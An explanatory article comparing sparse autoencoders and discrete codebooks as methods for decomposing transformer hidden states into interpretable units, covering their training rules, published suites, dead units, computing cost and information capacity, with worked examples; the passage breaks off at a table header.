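# Sparse autoencoders and discrete codebooks: two ways to split transformer hidden states into interpretable units

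## Hidden states and the two ways of splitting them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector of real numbers, often thousands of numbers long, called a hidden state. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and codebooks are two methods for rewriting a hidden state in terms of a few units picked from a large learned set, in the hope that each unit stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic or the months of the year. An SAE unit can be active weakly or strongly, while a codebook unit is either present or absent. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

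### What goes into a hidden state

The hidden state of a token starts out as an embedding, a vector that the model stores for each entry in its vocabulary. Every layer then adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two additions as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the vector coming into the layer, Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron, a small network of the classical kind. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Since each part only adds, the vector after any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have written up to that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel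 through which layers communicate.

An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give to each token so far, then copies a weighted mixture of information from those tokens' vectors into the current one. Heads are narrow, often 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the long middle vector are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a great deal of information has to share the same numbers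 in the stream.

"Hidden state" covers the stream itself and also the vector that a single head or MLP block writes into it. Researchers have decomposed both.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is little reason to expect the individual numbers in a residual stream state to be interpretable, because an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix connected to it, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different numbers. The middle vector of an MLP is different because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the individual axes a special status (a "privileged basis"). Even there, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language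 tokens and proper names.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. Only n vectors can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

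When features overlap, activating one looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. If features are rare, neighbours seldom occur together, so the overlap causes little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as active features ≪ neurons ≪ features, where ≪ means "far fewer than". Anyone who wants to undo superposition therefore looks for a large set of vectors, only a few of which are in use at once.

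It is unclear how well this picture fits large models, and Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in them as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

Neurons may also be easier to work with than is often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. About 200 MLP neurons gave near-perfect results, making the set about as small as one built from SAE units. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output vector, which has no privileged axes, instead of the neurons inside the MLP, and that choice alone makes the set about a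 hundred times larger. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. These results support using neurons as units, but the groups account for only a minority of prompts, and neither study gives meaning to the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

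### One formula, two rules

Both decompositions write a hidden state x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training sets the vectors d₁ to dₙ, and they stay the same for every input. The numbers z₁ to zₙ change from token to token and measure how active each unit is. The number of units, n, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues tested have 8 times as many units as dimensions. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) uses 10,000 vectors per codebook by default, and its largest model has a hidden size of 1,024.

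The two methods allow different values of z. In an SAE, the z's are non-negative real numbers, and only a few are above zero. Each dᵢ is a direction, its unit is called a latent, and zᵢ is the latent's strength. Most SAEs also add a vector that is the same for every input. In a codebook, every zᵢ is 0 or 1, and exactly k of them are 1, so the result is the sum of k stored vectors, called codes. Tamkin and colleagues choose the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to x, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths. Classical vector quantisation is the case k = 1, in which the nearest stored vector replaces x.

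The following case is small enough to work by hand. Let x = (1.4, 0.8), and take four vectors of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₄ = (0, −1)

d₂ is closest in direction to x, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, followed by d₁ at 0.87. The other two vectors have negative similarities. An SAE limited to one latent does best with d₂, at a strength equal to the projection of x onto it, 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.6. With two latents, solving a pair of linear equations gives strengths of 1/3 for d₁ and 4/3 for d₂, whereas a codebook uses its vectors without scaling them.

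| Rule | Sum | Result | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one active latent | 1.6 d₂ | (1.28, 0.96) | 0.20 |
| SAE, two active latents | 1/3 d₁ + 4/3 d₂ | (1.4, 0.8) | 0 |
| Vector quantisation, k = 1 | d₂ | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 |
| Codebook, k = 2 | d₁ + d₂ | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.45 |

If x doubles to (2.8, 1.6), the SAE's two strengths double as well, and the fit stays exact. The codebook selects the same two codes and returns (1.8, 0.6) again, with an error of 1.41.

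The example makes the SAE look more accurate than it would be in practice. In two dimensions, a suitable pair of directions always reproduces x exactly, but a few dozen latents cannot do that for a typical hidden state with thousands of dimensions. A real SAE also estimates its strengths with a quick formula that may not find the best ones. The example also makes the codebook look somewhat less accurate than it could be. SAE directions normally have length 1, but codes can have any length, so training could stretch d₂ to a length of 1.6 and cut the error at k = 1 from 0.63 to 0.20. A codebook that selects by cosine similarity would still return the same sum for x and 2x, because cosine similarity ignores length.

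### Sparsity and discreteness

The formula lets us distinguish sparsity from discreteness, which are easy to confuse. A decomposition is sparse if few units are active for any one token, and discrete if an active unit cannot vary in strength. A decomposition can have either property without the other.

| | Graded strength | On or off only |
|---|---|---|
| **Many units active** | Raw neurons | Binary codes |
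| **Few units active** | Sparse autoencoders | Codebooks |

Tamkin and colleagues object to raw neurons because they are dense and continuous. Because they are dense, many pieces of information mix in the same vector, and because they are continuous, no feature is ever completely off. A binary code in which every coordinate of the hidden state becomes 0 or 1, and a large share are 1, solves the second problem but not the first. *Codebook Features* uses a similar code for comparison, a vector of 1,024 coordinates, each rounded to one of 16 levels. This vector is discrete because it can take only finitely many values, but a reader would still have to interpret all 1,024 coordinates at once.

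The table places raw neurons by how many are active, not by how many are important. While the 200 neurons in Llama that handle verb agreement are doing so, the others also have non-zero values.

An SAE and a codebook with the same number of active units differ only in discreteness. If one has 50 active units and the other has 8, a difference in the results could come from either the discreteness or the number of active units.

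### Where the two methods come from

SAEs descend from sparse coding, which began as a theory of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned basis functions. They minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on spreading activity over many coefficients. Most of the learned basis functions were localised, oriented patterns at various scales, much like those that drive simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The method allows more basis functions than the input has dimensions, a case that *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined in detail.

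Olshausen and Field had to run a separate optimisation to find the coefficients for each image, which is too slow for the volume of hidden states in a language model. An autoencoder avoids this with an encoder, a small network that computes all the coefficients in one pass. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount that early SAEs learned features such as edges directly from images. In 2023 two groups, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, trained SAEs on the hidden states of language models. Some latents from a small one-layer model had meanings as compact as "citations in scientific papers".

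Engineers in signal processing developed vector quantisation to compress data. If sender and receiver share a list of vectors, called a codebook, the sender can transmit the number of the closest entry instead of the signal. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, put this step inside a neural network, the VQ-VAE, which they used to generate images, video and speech. An encoder turns an image, for instance, into continuous vectors, the network replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those entries. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, each entry should come to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) likens the fitting procedure to K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping points around centres.

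Tamkin and colleagues moved the codebook inside a transformer, after its attention heads or MLP blocks, and let k exceed 1. They also changed the aim, using compression to force the network to keep its information in units that a person might recognise.

### Frozen models and retrained models

Researchers normally train an SAE by running text through a model, recording its hidden states and fitting the SAE to them. The model's weights stay frozen, so whatever the researchers learn is about the original model. The weakness is that the latents add up to only an approximation of x, and the part they miss, the error term, may contain information that the model uses. Arora and colleagues count these error terms among the drawbacks of learned units.

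Tamkin and colleagues instead insert codebooks into a pretrained model and continue training the whole network. Only a sum of codes passes through each codebook, so there is no remainder to explain. The result is a new network, usually slightly less accurate than the original, and its codes need not correspond to anything in the original. In their experiments, accuracy dropped sharply when they froze the model and trained only the codebooks.

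Both types of unit can be learned either from a frozen model or while the model trains. One can fit a codebook to the recorded hidden states of a frozen model, and Barez and colleagues describe a family of methods that impose sparsity during training. A gap between a published SAE and a published codebook could therefore come from the retraining and have little to do with graded strength. In the worked example, a frozen model still computes with (1.4, 0.8), however badly the codebook approximates it. In a retrained network, the later layers receive (1.8, 0.6) and have been trained to use it.

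## How sparse autoencoders and codebooks are built and trained

### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which adds up the directions of the active latents. For a hidden state x, the two steps are

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc has one row per latent. Multiplying it by x gives the dot product of x with each row, and adding the bias b_enc gives each latent's pre-activation. The function σ turns the pre-activations into strengths and sets most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions d₁ to dₙ, and b_dec is a vector that the SAE adds for every input. The output x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x.

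Each latent therefore has a row for detecting and a column for writing. The worked example shows why the two should be free to differ. If the rows for d₁ and d₂ were simply d₁ and d₂, the encoder would assign x = (1.4, 0.8) strengths of 1.4 and 1.6. The sum would overshoot to (2.68, 0.96) because the two directions overlap, so part of x is counted twice. Rows of (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) give the correct strengths, 1/3 and 4/3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, starts training with W_enc equal to the transpose of W_dec and then lets the two matrices change independently.

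Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over a large sample of recorded hidden states. The typical length of a hidden state can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so McDougall and colleagues first rescale the states at each location to a mean squared length of 1. The same training settings then work throughout the model.

Minimizing reconstruction error alone does not make z sparse. An SAE with more latents than x has dimensions could reproduce x perfectly while using a large share of its latents for every token. It therefore also needs a way to keep most latents at zero, and SAEs differ mainly in how they do this.

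### Four ways to make the latents sparse

The language-model SAEs of 2023 used a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added a penalty on the total strength:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

This is the L1 penalty, and a larger λ pushes more latents to zero. The penalty works only if the decoder's directions have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged.

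The L1 penalty penalizes a latent's strength as well as whether it is active. Suppose that d₂ is the only latent available for x = (1.4, 0.8). The loss is then (z − 1.6)² + 0.04 + λz, which is lowest at z = 1.6 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best strength falls from 1.6 to 1.4, and the length of the error rises from 0.20 to 0.28. The SAE therefore systematically underestimates the strength of active latents, an effect called shrinkage. Because of this effect, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a TopK rule when they trained SAEs on a reasoning model in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*.

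TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the values that are kept. Peng and colleagues, who describe TopK SAEs as a common architecture in recent work, also apply a ReLU, which sets any negative values among the k to zero. This makes k an upper limit on the number of active latents, though an SAE with tens of thousands of latents will normally reach it.

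TopK gives every token the same number of latents, whether the token is a comma or a rare technical term. For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch, so tokens average k latents each, but a single token can have more or fewer. A token's latents then depend on the other tokens in the batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the BatchTopK rule after training. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release from the MATS research programme, provides BatchTopK SAEs for every residual stream layer of three Gemma models. "Matryoshka" refers to an addition to the loss that requires the first few latents to reconstruct x on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. This encourages the earliest latents to learn broad features.

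JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every latent i its own learned threshold θᵢ. A pre-activation above θᵢ passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. Their SAEs reconstructed the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B more accurately, at a given level of sparsity, than other recent designs. McDougall and colleagues describe the advantage as slight. The basic loss is

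L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. An active latent costs λ whether its strength is 0.6 or 6, which avoids shrinkage.

However, a count is hard to train on. Neural networks learn by gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the exact step function when computing the output but replaces it with a substitute when computing gradients. For JumpReLU, the substitute uses only the pre-activations in a narrow band around the threshold.

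The table below applies the four rules to two made-up tokens in an SAE with five latents. Token A has pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5, and token B has 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 and −1.0.

| Rule | Active for A | Active for B | What the rule fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, trained with an L1 penalty | 4 | 3 | Nothing directly; λ influences the average |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2 | 2 | The number for each token |
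| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3 | 1 | The average over the batch |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Nothing directly; λ influences the average |

In a real SAE, the L1 penalty would also have lowered the pre-activations during training, so fewer latents would remain than the first row shows.

### What the open SAE suites use

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers rely on sets that AI companies have published. The two largest recent sets follow different rules.

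McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU. Their suite covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs at every layer for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Widths run from about 16,000 latents to about a million. To steer the number of active latents towards a chosen target T, they replace the penalty λ‖z‖₀ with

λ(2/T)(‖z‖₀ − T)²

which grows in both directions, so a token with too few active latents also adds to the loss. The targets range from 10 to 150. The documentation for one of the models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends targets of 30 to 60 for most tasks and widths of 64,000 or 256,000. A second penalty acts on latents that are active too often. With an aggressive version of it, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

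*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses TopK with k = 50 or 100. It covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Most of its autoencoders have 16 times as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions, and some have 64 times as many. The team removed hidden states with extreme norms from the training data because they destabilised the reconstruction loss. Many of these belonged to the first token of a text.

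Both suites are trained mainly to reconstruct x, and reconstruction error counts every part of x equally, including parts that the model may not use. McDougall and colleagues add a short second phase for a few of their SAEs. They replace x with x̂ in the running model and also penalise the resulting change in the model's predictions. Gradients pass back through the model, but only the SAE's weights change.

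### Codebooks inside a network

Tamkin and colleagues also train the model's weights. They place codebooks where a transformer layer writes to the residual stream. Each attention head can have its own codebook, applied to the head's output just before the matrix that projects it into the stream. An MLP block can have one applied to its output just before that output is added to the stream. The stream remains an ordinary running sum because deep networks are hard to train without one.

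For each token, a codebook does the following:

1. It applies layer normalisation to the incoming vector, which brings its numbers to a standard scale. Call the result a.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between a and every code cᵢ, which is (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|).
3. It picks the k codes with the highest similarity.
4. It adds those codes together, without weights, and passes on the sum in place of a.

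The training loss has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg(a))

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The other term is the mean squared difference between the codebook's output C(a) and its input a, and Tamkin and colleagues set λ to 1. They added this reconstruction term because cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes could keep growing and make training unstable. The symbol sg means stop-gradient, which treats whatever is inside the brackets as a constant. The reconstruction term can therefore move the codes towards the hidden states, but not the reverse. They found that without the stop-gradient, the term damaged the network's capabilities.

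Choosing the top k codes also has no useful gradient, so training again needs a straight-through estimator. In the backward pass, the estimator copies the gradient at the codebook's output to its input. In the example with k = 2, the codebook replaces (1.4, 0.8) with d₁ + d₂ = (1.8, 0.6). If a smaller first coordinate in the output would reduce the loss, the incoming vector receives that gradient, and the earlier layers learn to produce a smaller first coordinate. The chosen codes, d₁ and d₂, also receive the gradient, while d₃ and d₄ receive nothing. The gradient for the incoming vector is only a rough guide, because moving that vector doesn't change the output until a different code enters the top k. It was still accurate enough to train 24-layer networks with a codebook in every layer.

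Adding codebooks to a pretrained model takes less compute than training from scratch, and most of Tamkin and colleagues' runs took 15,000 steps on one to four A100 GPUs. Their biggest model has 24 layers with 16 heads each and one codebook per head, for a total of 384 attention codebooks with 10,000 codes each. Each code has 64 dimensions, the width of a head, so the codes add about 246 million parameters to a model that had 410 million.

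#### Grouped codebooks

A single codebook worked less well after an MLP block than after an attention head, and raising k brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues got better results by splitting the MLP's output into 16 equal pieces and giving each its own smaller codebook, a design they call grouped codebooks. Engineers use the same idea, called product quantisation, to compress vectors for search. Training was also more stable, and accuracy 4 to 5% higher, when the codes had a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network.

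Grouping makes the activations much less sparse, though. With 16 groups and k = 64 in each, 1,024 codes are active at once, which equals the number of dimensions in the MLP's output. Attention codebooks are grouped similarly, because each head's output is a separate piece. With k = 8 per head, 128 codes are active per layer.

### Codebooks fitted to a frozen model

A codebook for a frozen model is trained, like an SAE, to reconstruct recorded hidden states rather than with a next-token loss. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, VQLC, and applies it to the last layer of four language models on text classification tasks. VQLC has 400 codes, and exactly one is active for each token.

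VQLC first passes the hidden state x through an encoder:

y = LN(W_proj x + b_proj + r(x))

LN is layer normalisation, and r is a small two-layer network with 128 numbers in the middle. Most of the work falls to the linear part, W_proj x, and r adds a limited nonlinear correction. The next step picks the code eⱼ closest to y in ordinary distance:

j* = the j for which ‖y − eⱼ‖² is smallest

A decoder then reconstructs the hidden state from the chosen code, e*:

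x̂ = W_rec e* + b_rec + r′(e*)

where r′ is a second small network. The decoder has no information about x except which code it received. With 400 codes, then, VQLC has only 400 possible outputs. The encoder can change which hidden states end up sharing a code, but the result is still one fixed vector from a list, as in classical vector quantisation.

The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖y − sg(e*)‖²

with β = 0.25. The first term trains the encoder and decoder, with a straight-through estimator carrying the gradient from e* back to y. The second term is the commitment loss. It pulls the encoder's output towards the code it has just been assigned, so that assignments do not keep flipping while the encoder learns. Compared with the reconstruction term of Tamkin and colleagues, the stop-gradient is on the other side. In VQLC the vectors move towards the codes, and in the retrained networks the codes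 move towards the vectors.

Something must still move the codes in VQLC, and for this Yu and colleagues use moving averages instead of gradients. For each code they keep a running count cⱼ and a running sum sⱼ, and update both after every batch:

cⱼ ← 0.99 cⱼ + 0.01 × (number of tokens assigned to code j)

sⱼ ← 0.99 sⱼ + 0.01 × (sum of y over those tokens)

eⱼ ← sⱼ / cⱼ

If a code has a running count of 10 and receives 20 tokens, it moves about 2% of the way towards their average. The procedure is a gradual form of K-means.

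The starting positions of the codes also matter. Yu and colleagues choose them from the encoder's outputs with a farthest-first rule. The first code starts at the output farthest from the mean, and each later code starts at the output farthest from its nearest chosen code. This spreads the codes over the whole space instead of crowding them into dense regions. To compare this rule with random starting positions, they removed a code's direction from the hidden state and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The change was larger with farthest-first in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and larger with random positions in the fourth. They varied other settings on one combination, where changing β to 0.1 or 0.5, or the number of codes to 200 or 800, lowered the same measure only from 0.729 to between 0.712 and 0.720.

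After training, Yu and colleagues freeze everything and run the training texts through again. For each code, they collect the tokens assigned to it, which a person can read. They then average those tokens' encoded vectors and use the average as the concept's direction instead of the code itself, because the code is still influenced by earlier stages of training.

#### From one layer to another

CLVQ-VAE, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, predicts a later layer's hidden states instead of reconstructing those of the same layer. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) train it, for example, to predict BERT's layer 12 hidden states from those of layer 8. It also has 400 codes, uses one per token, and is trained with moving-average updates and a commitment loss (β = 0.1).

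The encoder mixes the original vector with a transformed copy:

y = (1 − α)x + α LN(Wx + b)

The system learns α, but Garg and colleagues cap it at 0.5 because letting the copy replace the original entirely left more of the codebook unused. During training, the method finds the five nearest codes and draws one at random to pass forward, with probability proportional to exp(−‖y − eⱼ‖²/τ), where the temperature τ is 1.

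The starting codes come from K-means, either the ordinary version or a spherical one that groups vectors by direction. In a test that removes a concept from the hidden state and measures how far a classifier's accuracy falls, ordinary K-means gave the best result in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. When language models judged the concepts, those from spherical K-means won 62.5% of pairwise comparisons, against 58.3% for ordinary K-means and 25% for random starting codes. Tamkin and colleagues, however, found no benefit from K-means initialisation in their setting, where the rest of the network can adapt to the starting codes.

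The decoder is the part of CLVQ-VAE that differs most from VQLC. It is a six-layer transformer that reads the codes for the whole text and can also use the encoder's unquantised outputs. Garg and colleagues intend these outputs to carry low-level detail so that the codes can represent broader concepts. However, this lets information bypass the codebook, so a good reconstruction is weaker evidence of what the codes contain than it is in VQLC, where the decoder depends on the code alone.

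### Dead units

Some units in both SAEs and codebooks are never active on the test data. These dead units use memory but contribute nothing, so the effective size of an SAE or codebook can be much smaller than its listed size.

Dead units arise because training mainly improves the units that are in use. In a TopK SAE, a latent outside the top k has a strength of zero, so the reconstruction error gives no gradient to its row or its column. In the networks of Tamkin and colleagues, a code that is not chosen also gets no gradient. Codes updated by moving averages have the same problem. If no tokens go to code j, sⱼ and cⱼ both shrink by 1% per batch and their ratio stays the same, so the code does not move while the encoder's outputs drift away from it. Meanwhile, the units in use fit the data better and are chosen for even more of it.

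One way to repair unused latents in an SAE is to give them a gradient. *Qwen-Scope* does this with an auxiliary loss, weighted at 1/32, that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. The loss follows work by Gao and colleagues in 2024. Almost all of the finished SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents. Another option is to start with weak sparsity and tighten it. Cheng and colleagues lower k from 200 to 20 over the first half of the first pass through the data, and McDougall and colleagues raise their sparsity penalty from zero over 50,000 steps. Both schedules were meant to stabilise training in general, but they also keep more latents in use early on.

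If a code has received no tokens for 100 training steps, VQLC treats it as dead and moves it to one of the encoder outputs that currently lie farthest from their assigned code, with at most two such moves per step. When Yu and colleagues later compared VQLC with SAEs on a Qwen and a Gemma model, 397 to 399 of the 400 codes had tokens assigned to them. In a test on RoBERTa, removing a concept changed 88% of predictions when VQLC moved its dead codes and 83% when it didn't. Random sampling among the nearest codes, as in CLVQ-VAE, can prevent dead codes, because a code that is only third or fourth nearest still gets some tokens.

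#### How many codes go unused

Tamkin and colleagues made no such repairs, and most of their codes died. The clearest count comes from a four-layer transformer they trained on sequences from a finite-state machine. The machine moves at random among 100 states, each written as two digits. Every attention head and MLP block had a codebook of 10,000 codes with k = 1. The table shows how many codes were active at least once in about 1.3 million test tokens.

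| Codebook on | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention head | 40 | 293 | 1,482 | 690 |
| Second attention head | 45 | 367 | 3,071 | 282 |
| Third attention head | 41 | 657 | 1,103 | 315 |
| Fourth attention head | 49 | 460 | 1,499 | 1,233 |
| MLP block | 11 | 1,027 | 943 | 247 |

In total, 13,855 of the 200,000 codes were active, so 93% were dead. This is less of a problem than it would be in a task with 10,000 things to distinguish at each point. The first MLP block used 11 codes, and Tamkin and colleagues found that codes there respond to individual tokens. The only tokens in the sequences are the ten digits. The surplus may even help training find good codes, since models that began with fewer codes ended up less accurate than models that began with more than they needed.

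Dead codes are the extreme case of uneven use. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes were active extremely often and a great many hardly ever, much like words in a language. A count of dead codes does not measure this unevenness. Garg and colleagues measure it with perplexity, the number of codes that, if used equally often, would be as varied as the actual usage. Perplexity is K when all K codes in a codebook are used equally often. They define utilisation as perplexity divided by K, and they measured it for CLVQ-VAE with RoBERTa on film reviews.

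| Codes in the codebook (K) | Perplexity | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.1 | 60.2% |
| 100 | 49.6 | 49.6% |
| 400 | 139.2 | 34.8% |
| 800 | 168.4 | 21.1% |
| 1,200 | 184.9 | 15.4% |

Tripling the codebook from 400 to 1,200 codes raised the effective number by only a third. Garg and colleagues chose 400, arguing that a small codebook forces different concepts to share a code and a large one may break concepts into fragments. Uneven use alone could produce the 34.8% figure, so it does not mean that 65% of the codes were dead. Sampling temperature made little difference to utilisation, with validation perplexity staying between 207 and 220 across the temperatures they tried.

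### Computing cost

The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 latents for hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, so the encoder needs 268 million multiplications per token. If the decoder multiplies all of W_dec by z, it needs another 268 million, nearly all of them by zero. Tamkin and colleagues consider it an advantage of codebooks that they need only one large matrix product. After finding the k most similar codes, a codebook only has to add k vectors.

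They acknowledge that the zeros in an SAE may narrow the gap. With TopK, the gap nearly disappears. At k = 50, a decoder that skips the zeros needs about 205,000 multiplications, less than a thousandth of what the encoder needs. McDougall and colleagues use a version of existing software that skips the zeros to train SAEs that span several layers.

Fast search libraries such as FAISS can reduce the computation needed for the remaining product by finding the stored vectors with the highest dot product without carrying out the full matrix multiplication. Tamkin and colleagues used FAISS to speed up their codebook models and measured how many tokens per second each version generated on an A100 GPU.

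| Model size | Original model | Codebooks with FAISS | Codebooks without FAISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 57.5 | 37.4 (−35%) | 27.9 (−51%) |
| 410 million parameters | 14.8 | 7.2 (−51%) | 4.6 (−69%) |

Fast search recovers some of the lost speed, but the larger model still runs at half its original speed. The same search libraries could in principle work for an SAE, because a TopK encoder also needs only its largest pre-activations, which are dot products plus a bias.

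A more important difference for anyone running a model is that a codebook model must use its codebooks for every token it generates, while an SAE for a frozen model only has to run when somebody wants to inspect or change a hidden state, and only at the layers of interest. SAEs take up far more space, though. One of the SAEs for Qwen3-8B has about 537 million parameters, so a set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model.

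Training a small codebook on a frozen model needs the fewest computing resources of these options. Yu and colleagues timed VQLC on 2,048-dimensional hidden states from a Qwen model. It processed half a million tokens in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB of memory, because it works through the data in small batches and the codebook stays the same size. K-means was slightly faster, at seven minutes, but needed 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering, an older method that compares every pair of tokens, took 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens and 229 GB for 200,000, and failed on anything larger.

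## How many bits the active units can carry

A codebook can output only a finite number of different sums. The base-2 logarithm of that number is its channel capacity, the most bits it can pass on for one token. An SAE has no such hard limit because its latents' strengths are real numbers, but one can count the bits needed to record which latents are active, and their strengths to a chosen precision.

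### The capacity of a codebook

Suppose a codebook has C codes and k of them are active. Its output depends only on which codes it selects, since the order makes no difference to a sum. There are "C choose k" possible selections, so

capacity = ⌈log₂ (C choose k)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole bit. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, log₂ 10,000 is 13.3 and the capacity is 14 bits. With k = 8, naming eight codes one after another takes 8 × 13.3 = 106.3 bits, but this counts every selection 40,320 times, once for each order of the eight. Subtracting log₂ 40,320 = 15.3 leaves 91 bits. Tamkin and colleagues compare codebooks of this size with ordinary vectors:

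| What passes through | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Vector of 1,024 numbers, 16 bits each | 16,384 |
| Vector of 1,024 numbers, 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |

Each additional active code adds slightly fewer bits than the one before. The ninth adds 10.1 bits and the 101st adds 6.6. Doubling the size of the codebook adds about k bits.

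The first two rows measure storage, and a hidden state may hold far less information than its storage allows. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2 1B by converting them to binary codes. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify a value when common values get short descriptions. The entropy at each layer rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers.

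### The bits in an SAE's description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending hidden states to somebody who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to state which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how strong it is, which takes B bits. An upper bound on the total is therefore

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

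Their example is a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with about 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active for a typical token. They set B to 7 because the activations are 8-bit numbers that are never negative, so the sign bit can be dropped. The total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the hidden state would take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each, or 6,144 with a sign bit for each. The SAE's message is shorter partly because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance in the hidden states.

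The bound of 1,405 bits includes the bits that encode the order of the latents, which the receiver does not need. The figures in the next table that ignore order come from applying the codebook formula to the GPT-2 SAE's set of active latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not give these figures.

| Part of the message | Listed in order | Unordered |
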